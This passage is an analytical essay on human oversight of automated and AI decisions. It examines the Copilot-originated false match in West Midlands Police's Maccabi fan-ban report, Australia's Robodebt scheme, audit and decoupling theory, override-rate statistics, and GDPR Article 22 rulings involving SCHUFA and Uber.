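The force initially planned for the supporters to come. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, the "tipping point" was the force's assessment of the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Officers discussed that match with Dutch police commanders by video on 1 October 2025. They briefed the safety group on 7 October and again on 16 October, when the group decided on the ban. The decision drew heavy public criticism, including from the Prime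 Minister, and the group met again on 24 October to consider a written police report.

That report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In a letter to the committee in January 2026, Guildford (2026), then the force's Chief Constable, explained where the error came from. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager had asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, when Maccabi last played in the UK. The manager emailed the results the same day to the silver commander, the officer who plans an operation, and the silver commander noted the match in the operation's plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it to the gold group, which sets the strategy. Five weeks later it appeared in the report to the safety group.

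Anyone in this chain could have checked West Ham's past fixtures in a minute or two. If five readers each missed 40 per cent of errors independently, all five would miss a given error only about 1 per cent of the time. But these readers were hardly independent, because each received the match from a colleague as an established fact, and the more often it appeared in police documents, the more reliable it must have looked.

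The force's explanation of the error changed several times. On 1 December Guildford told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google. He also told inspectors that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report, but another interviewee told them that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. Guildford then wrote to the committee to apologise. In the letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he said that he and the Assistant Chief Constable had believed the Google explanation until 9 January.

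The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Later evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not tell him about it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee had specifically asked Guildford about AI five weeks before that. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". When a chief constable answers for his force in Parliament, his account is only as good as what his staff tell him, but he can ask them for the original search.

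### The AI error and the other failings

In January 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the head of the police inspectorate (Cooke, 2026), listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. The table shows five of them.

| What the force told the safety group | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham | No such match took place; an interviewee traced it to Copilot |
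| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 in Amsterdam, and had mentioned 5,000 for another match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
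| The violence injured several Dutch officers | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke linked only the West Ham match to AI. In February, the Home Affairs Committee said it had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. It said some of this material appeared in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. In it, the commander claimed that people "were thrown into the river", but the committee does not specify which claims in the letter came from Copilot.

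The false match probably did not cause the ban. It first reached the safety group in the written report, after the 16 October decision, and the sentence Cooke quotes mentions no disorder. The claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more. Cooke found that the oral briefings on 7 and 16 October avoided most of the inaccuracies, but thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. The group's chair described the 24 October meeting as a "wholly fresh consideration", so the written report may have helped to keep the ban in place.

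Most of the other failings had nothing to do with AI. The officer taking notes by hand during the video call with the Dutch police turned them into an email eight days later and disposed of the originals, so Cooke could not establish what the Dutch had said. The force did not ask police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. Some of the material in the written report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

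The force also played down conflicting evidence. In early September it had received high-confidence intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Yet it told the committee that the main risks included violence by Maccabi supporters. A representative of a Jewish security charity had warned officers that he did not speak for the local community, but the force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban.

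Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessment. Most of the errors made the supporters seem more dangerous, which supports this conclusion, because careless mistakes would have made them seem less dangerous about as often. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation.

The safety group was supposed to be the independent check. Its chair asked the force for a clearer rationale on 9 October and received the gold commander's inaccurate letter. The Home Affairs Committee found that the group had not challenged the police evidence enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. This was a poor way to test the decision because it let the force strengthen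 its case after the decision had been made.

The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In its final report, the inspectorate recommends quality checks on any intelligence that police prepare with AI, and says members of safety groups should declare when they have used it. With a declaration, the silver commander would have known to check the West Ham match. But a declaration would not have exposed an exaggeration that an officer wrote without AI, so the force also needs to check every claim against its source.

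### Who takes the blame?

The ban shows how easily responsibility can shift among the bodies involved in a decision. In the parliamentary statement *West Midlands Police*, Home Secretary Mahmood said that the council decided on the safety group's advice, and that the group acted on the force's recommendation. The elected Police and Crime Commissioner, whose job includes holding the Chief Constable to account, had written that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police" and that accountability lay with the safety group. But the Home Affairs Committee called the force's input the main driver of the decision. All these statements can be true, since the force supplied most of the reasons and the council had the formal power to decide.

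In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator often takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts concentrated on human error and paid less attention to how the automated systems had confused their operators.

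Safety researchers had made a similar point. *Perspectives on Human Error* distinguishes the "sharp end", where pilots or nurses do the work, from the "blunt end", where managers, regulators and suppliers control those workers' resources and incentives. Investigators who stop at the operator's mistake miss the conditions that led to it. In the insurance example, the handler is at the sharp end, and the vendor and the executive are at the blunt end.

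Experiments on blame only partly support Elish. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in the same role. So people don't automatically blame the human, but a human who shares a mistake with a machine, such as a handler who approves a wrong recommendation, may take more than a fair share of the blame.

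Mock-jury studies suggest that clinicians also risk more blame if they reject an AI's advice. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found that people judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it.

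A radiologist who overrules a correct AI has made a decision of her own, so these findings don't describe a moral crumple zone. They still give clinicians a reason to follow the AI when unsure, because overruling it leaves evidence that a patient's lawyer can use. That would make clinicians less independent of the system they are supposed to check. However, the participants individually read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear both sides and discuss the evidence before they decide.

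The West Midlands case does not fit Elish's pattern well either, because much of the blame has gone to people near the top. The Home Secretary told MPs that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and Newswav's *West Midlands Police admits mistakes made over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* quotes her as placing "ultimate responsibility" for the force's failure on the Chief Constable. He had retired by 16 January. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

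The staff member, the person closest to the AI, is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Unlike Elish's operators, this person seems to have had real control, because checking the search result would have been easy. But it would also have been easy to check at any later stage, and several more senior people cited the match without doing so. The IOPC had made no findings by then, and says that the notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

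It is also unclear what the briefing caused. The IOPC says that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but Cooke dates the original decision to 16 October. If Cooke is right, the people who wrote the briefing may be to blame for misleading the safety group when it reconsidered the ban, but the briefing cannot have caused the original decision. An investigation that judges each person's contribution, as Thompson recommends, has to establish the order of these events.

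Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of human oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. Professionals learn to judge difficult cases partly by consulting colleagues, and Banks worries that a confident AI answer will make that seem unnecessary. Her argument is theoretical, and she does not measure how often this happens, but it addresses relationships that a test of one reviewer and one screen leaves out.

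Her theory explains part of what happened in Birmingham. The Home Affairs Committee thought that earlier contact with Jewish supporters might have changed the force's view of the Maccabi fans. But working relationships also spread the false match, because officers trusted what their colleagues sent them. Colleagues who rely on each other's work can all make the same mistake, so an organisation needs some people to check the evidence for themselves before they hear what the others think. The Dutch police could have done this for the claims about Amsterdam, and they disputed some of them when *The Sunday Times* asked in November, after the match was played.

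## Why do controls that pass inspection fail in use?

Birmingham had a safety advisory group that met before the match, so an inspector who checked only those two facts would have found nothing wrong. Careless reviewers cause some failures of this kind, and the way an organisation adopts, audits, rewards and staffs its controls causes others. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented example, because a public inquiry obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses.

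### The Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated process to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who owed nothing. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for its policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated both departments. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

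Robodebt was simple automation, and Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that it was not an AI system. The software applied fixed rules to figures from the tax office, and a clerk could have checked the sums on paper, so nobody could blame the result on a model too complex to understand.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whatever period the employer had declared, which was often the whole year. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared each share with the income the person had reported.

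Suppose a woman works for the first half of the tax year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. In this simplified example, her A$600 benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | She earned $2,000 in each | She earned $1,000 in each |
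| Last 13 fortnights | She earned nothing | She earned $1,000 in each |
| Benefit due in each of the last 13 | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $175 |
| Overpayment | None | 13 × $425 = $5,525 |

A 10 per cent penalty would bring her false debt to about $6,078. The same calculation would have been right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains that many people on benefits don't earn a steady income. Students are especially unlikely to do so, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

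For years, Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's only to choose files for review. Each year its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt dropped these steps in most cases and left recipients to disprove the figure online. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months.

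In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, the number of files it used to review in a year. Its pilots had already shown that only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. If someone didn't reply, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. People who logged on and confirmed their annual total could also receive a debt based on averaging, without any warning. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

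The departments had many warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and said that no new legislation was needed |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | The Australian Council of Social Service and the news media reported false debts, unannounced debt collectors and a young man's suicide | Ministers defended the scheme and said the system had not changed |
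| During the scheme | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove one woman's debt, which she had challenged in court | Human Services chose to recalculate her debt to nil, and sought the Solicitor-General's advice |
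| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence | In November the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging |

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives the most recent official figures. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In May 2020 it announced it would refund what people had paid and cancel the rest. It paid $112 million in a 2021 class-action settlement and agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more in a second, which the court approved in June 2026. The second settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

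The welfare package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, roughly the total of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

### Controls that bring legitimacy

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested why organisations keep controls that do little. When outsiders can't easily judge an organisation's work, they look for the departments, procedures and qualified staff they expect it to have. Adopting these makes the organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and support even if the work doesn't improve. If the procedures get in the way of the work, the organisation can keep them on paper while its staff do the job in whatever way is practical. Meyer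 and Rowan called this decoupling, and predicted that such organisations would also try to avoid close inspection.

Human review of AI fits this description well. A regulator can easily see that an insurer has a review policy, but not what share of errors its handlers catch. The insurer gains credibility as soon as it adopts the policy, and measuring the catch rate might reduce that credibility. This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations ran largely on good faith, with everyone assuming that colleagues were doing their jobs properly.

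Human Services followed its rules on tribunal decisions in a similarly limited way. The law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant decisions. Human Services had also agreed to refer to Social Services any decision that involved a significant legal error or was likely to attract media attention. The Royal Commission found that the decisions against averaging met these criteria. Human Services obeyed the tribunal in each case, but it did not refer the decisions until mid-2018 and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders had little chance of noticing the pattern.

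Deliberate concealment is another possible explanation, since it would produce the same gap between rules and practice as decoupling. The Royal Commission also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Meyer and Rowan's paper was theoretical and proposed ways to test its claims. A single scandal can illustrate their theory but can't show how common decoupling is.

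### Audits that check the procedure

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. This is cheaper, and auditors can do it without being experts in the work. But it encourages organisations to produce evidence that a step took place, regardless of what the step achieved. Even a test of operating effectiveness has this weakness if the auditor accepts a signature as proof that someone read the file.

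The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in early 2017. In April he reported many technical problems, but he was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts from the information available to it and that its rules reflected the law. Human Services had paused the online system in January. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it resumed after the Ombudsman's report.

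For the woman in the example, the available information was an annual income of $26,000, which the software would have divided by 26 correctly every time. To find out whether the debts were real, the Ombudsman's staff could have sampled a few hundred and obtained the employers' pay records, as compliance officers used to do.

Officials also misled the Ombudsman. Social Services gave him legal advice from 2017 that supported averaging "as a last resort", but at first withheld the doubts its lawyers had expressed in 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address those doubts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing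 the 2015 Cabinet proposal. It found that the four other people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The weakness of the Ombudsman's method therefore only partly explains his conclusion. Still, officials would have found it harder to explain away a sample of pay records, because the evidence would have come from employers. Ministers and officials later cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. An inspection that misses the main fault can do more harm than no inspection, because it gives the organisation an answer to its critics. Green makes a similar objection to human oversight policies.

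### Targets and the cost of disagreeing

An organisation can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. Suppose a claims handler has seven and a half hours to finish 120 files. Approving a recommendation takes her three minutes. Rejecting one takes 18, because she has to write her reasons and telephone a manager. If she rejects x files, she needs

3 × (120 − x) + 18x = 360 + 15x minutes

She has 450 minutes, so she can reject at most six files, or 5 per cent, and still meet her target. In the earlier audit, 10 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. At that rate, 12 of her 120 files would contain a wrong recommendation. The written policy gives her full authority to reject all 12, but even if she recognised every one, she would have to approve six of them or miss the target.

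At Human Services, the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Employees designing the system left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Beach quotes the Royal Commission's finding that, as senior officials became aware of the minister's drive for savings, "a pervasive sense of pressure filtered down the management hierarchy".

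This pressure seems to have affected the lawyers. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 advice in favour of averaging was wrong, and that the lawyer who wrote it had been influenced by pressure. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power. These findings describe people who had reason to expect that objecting would have bad consequences for them. However, they come from one scheme, and nobody can observe what the same officials would have done without a savings target.

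Some manufacturers try to protect workers who stop production. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. An insurer could do something similar by leaving rejected files out of a handler's daily target.

### Controls that don't grow with the system

A control can also fail because the organisation leaves it unchanged while conditions around it change. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that with AI, each additional decision takes very little effort, but a person still has to spend time explaining or correcting a disputed one. The essay calls this growing gap an "accountability lag". It proposes judging institutions by their "accountability elasticity", which is how much their capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct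 mistakes grows as they use a system more.

The essay gives no formula, but economists would normally define such an elasticity as

elasticity = percentage growth in accountability capacity ÷ percentage growth in decisions

When the insurer's handlers went from 30 files a day to 120, the number of files grew by 300 per cent but the time available for review did not grow, so the elasticity was zero. If the insurer had doubled the number of handlers, the elasticity would have been 100 ÷ 300, or about 0.33, and each file would have received 7.5 minutes of review, down from 15. Keeping review at 15 minutes per file would have required an elasticity of 1.

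By this measure, Robodebt was designed to have an elasticity of zero or less. Volume grew about 52-fold, from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week, and the department intended to use fewer staff on each case. It later had to bring in many temporary workers, but mainly to handle enquiries from people who had received the notices.

The essay argues its case without measuring any institution's elasticity. It also treats different kinds of accountability too much alike. Reading individual files takes more people as the number of files grows, but correcting a shared fault may not. A single tribunal ruling that averaging can't prove a debt was enough, in principle, to correct every averaged debt. Human Services already had several such rulings and needed a way to get them to someone who would change the method. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a system for bringing significant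 tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention.

The essay's practical test is still good. An organisation asks who would review the additional decisions, stop the system and investigate its failures if it used the system a hundred times as much. An insurer that would rely on the same twelve people can see before it expands that they may not be able to keep up.

A control can go out of date even if the number of cases stays the same, as Citigroup's price limit did. Staff can also start using a new tool before the organisation has any control over it. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, call this "speed asymmetry": an employee can adopt an AI tool in minutes, but a government may need months or years to write rules for it. They cite a 2023 UK Cabinet Office warning against putting sensitive data into AI tools,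 issued after civil servants were already using them widely. The apparently unauthorised use of Copilot at West Midlands Police also fits this description.

The paper also proposes that speed asymmetry makes every other kind of failure worse, but does not test this. Salahuddin and colleagues built their list of failures from existing literature, mostly on cybersecurity, and say that interviews and case studies to validate it are still to come. Their work supports the modest claim that rules tend to come after the tools, but can't show how often the delay leads to harm.

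### Authority that nobody has used

A job description may give a reviewer the power to stop a decision even though no one has ever seen her use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an unused and untested power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact". They want organisations to publish the name of the person who owns each important decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can check, and evidence that someone has used the power to stop or tested it under independent observation. If nobody has done either, the organisation should say so.

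They are mainly concerned with companies that develop advanced AI, but they apply the same questions to hospitals, banks and insurers. An insurer, for example, could usefully count how many refusals its handlers changed last year and how many of those changes managers reversed. If managers reversed most of them, the handlers would have little authority in practice, even if the manual grants it.

A successful drill can show that the stop mechanism works and that the person knows how to use it. Because a drill costs the company nothing, it does not show whether she would halt a profitable system on a busy day against her manager's wishes.

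*Who Can Say No?* also presents an argument rather than measurements. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on practices in fields such as banking, aviation and medicine, but acknowledge that none of the theories they cite establishes that their proposals will work.

Robodebt also shows that using a power isn't always enough. Tribunal members overruled the department, and it complied each time, but their authority covered only the case in front of them. The Ombudsman could have questioned the scheme's legality in his 2017 report but chose not to. He raised it again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

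### What paper controls can still do

Written controls still have value because they create duties, and people can sue or complain when an organisation breaks them. The case against Cigna, for example, depends partly on the health plans' requirement that a medical director decide. Without that requirement, a doctor who never opened a file would not have broken any promise in the plans.

Written procedures also leave records. The 2015 briefing that asked ministers to approve Robodebt noted Social Services' advice that the scheme would need new legislation. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the class-action lawyers had not seen when they settled in 2021. These documents supported new allegations that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants used them to try to reopen the settlement, which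 led to a new one with up to $475 million in compensation.

This is a good reason to keep even a weak control while improving it. But the records did not protect anyone while Robodebt was running. The 2014 advice was in the files for the whole life of the scheme, and the full story came out only after a change of government and a public inquiry. Written controls are most useful to people who have the money, time or legal power to obtain the records, and few welfare recipients have any of these.

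### What does a low override rate mean?

An organisation may reply that its reviewers rarely reject the AI's output because the output is nearly always right. This could well be true. The share of outputs that reviewers reject, the override rate, depends on the AI's error rate (e), the catch rate (h) and the false override rate (f):

override rate = h·e + f·(1 − e)

Very different combinations can produce the same override rate. In the table, two insurers each review 1,000 recommendations and override 2 per cent of them.

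| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Poor AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers reject | 18 | 15 |
| Correct ones that reviewers reject | 2 | 5 |
| Total rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 90 |

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops may indicate either vigilant supervision or weak control earlier in the process. They recommend recording why people intervened as well as how often. Setting a target for the override rate would be harmful, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

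The insurers would need other data to find out which column they are in.

| Extra data | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Poor AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found on redoing 300 randomly chosen approvals | About 1 | About 26 |
| Errors caught out of 20 planted ones | About 18 | About 3 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 90% | 75% |
| Override rate after a faulty update | Rises sharply | Barely changes |

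Checking the approvals reveals much more about the difference between the two insurers than checking the overrides, because the missed errors are among the approvals and most overrides are right at both insurers. The overrides are easier to check, since there are only 20 and each comes with a written reason. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the catch rate will be misleading.

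Comparing reviewers can also help. If the insurer assigns files at random and one handler rejects 6 per cent while another rejects almost none, they can't both be applying the policy correctly. Similar rates would prove less, because the handlers might all be approving everything.

Appeals are weaker evidence because many people never file one. Under Robodebt, former welfare recipients had often moved house or stopped checking their online accounts, so many never saw the notice. Others could not get old payslips from employers that had closed. A low rate of successful challenges would therefore have been very poor evidence of how many debts were real.

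## When does "a human made the decision" hold up in law?

When someone challenges a decision, the organisation often replies that the software only made a recommendation and a person decided. In the European Union, whether the decision was legal can depend on whether that is true.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

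Much therefore depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved.

| | Meaningful human involvement | No meaningful human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Does Article 22 restrict the decision? | No | Yes, unless one of the three exceptions applies |
| Can the person demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision? | Not under Article 22 | Yes, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent; otherwise the authorising law must provide safeguards |
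| Must the organisation give information about the system's logic? | Disputed | Yes |

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid these duties just by placing an employee between the software and the customer. Spain's regulator quotes the guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidelines also expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

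### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After it sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

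The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

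In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that automatically generating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, describes how the court relied on the gap in protection that would otherwise arise. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

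The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was illegal. According to the law firm Michalsons, it left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provides an exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts about this, because the German provision covers only the use of a score, not its calculation.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's observation that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360 concludes that the involvement of bank employees made no difference, because they nearly always followed the score. This goes somewhat further than the ruling, which was about SCHUFA's conduct, not the quality of any employee's review. Still, a bank would find it hard to argue that its staff decide freely if they almost never depart from the score.

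But a high rate of agreement is imperfect evidence of strong reliance. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 950 of them without the scores, the scores may have changed very little. If they would have refused only 600, the scores account for at least 370 refusals. The bank could test this by having staff decide a random sample of applications without the scores. The CJEU did not require such a test, and it set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

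The ruling could also affect the company that supplies the insurer's claims software. Suppose the software scores each claim on the likelihood of a gradual leak, and the insurer refuses nearly every claim with a high score. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the supplier might be making an automated decision about a householder it has never dealt with. But the ruling concerned credit scores, and a court would have to extend it to insurance.

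### The Uber drivers in court

According to Uber, its staff did review individual cases, unlike SCHUFA's. Four drivers sued the company in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Three of them had received messages that did not specify what they had allegedly done.

Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software looked for signs of fraud and that a specialised team then investigated. It said it deactivated an account only if two members of the team agreed. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted this explanation and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

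On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced these decisions. The judges also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to a summary of their reasoning in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Kraków, and Uber had not shown its checks to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before its final decision.

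The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account. The driver did not dispute this, and the judges considered the interview enough to make human intervention plausible.

The district court accepted a description of how the review was designed, while the appeal court wanted evidence of how it had operated in each driver's case, a distinction auditors would recognise. Even with a rule that two employees must agree, both could have approved whatever the software flagged. The interview was better evidence, but not conclusive, because an employee can hold an interview after making up her mind.

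The appeal court also ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the automated decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), later investigated a different set of Uber's decisions. A French human rights organisation had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the case went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000.

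The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and says Uber has since stopped both violations.

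Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. Uber also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the AP. It said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

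That figure leaves out most of the case because it covers only one of the years in question and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, for example after flagging a trip as a detour taken to raise the fare. Even a brief suspension costs a driver income, and no human decided to impose it. An insurer that automatically freezes payments while it investigates a claim should consider whether the freeze is itself a decision with significant effects.

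The AP could have fined Uber up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* gives that turnover as about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion and the actual fine was about 1.85 per cent of turnover. Published summaries do not show how much of the fine relates to the automated decisions and how much to the lack of information.

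Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had issued a final decision. The fine could well change, since companies have challenged or overturned nearly 40 per cent of the total value of GDPR fines, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites. The appeal may also settle whether a human took part in the permanent deactivations for low ratings.

A separate Dutch class action covers much more of Uber's business. WIE International, the foundation that brought it, argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the payment for each trip and chooses which driver to offer the trip to. A person could hardly review each of these decisions in the few seconds available. If a court agrees that the decisions significantly affect drivers, Uber would probably have to rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22.

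### What the Dutch regulator expects of reviewers

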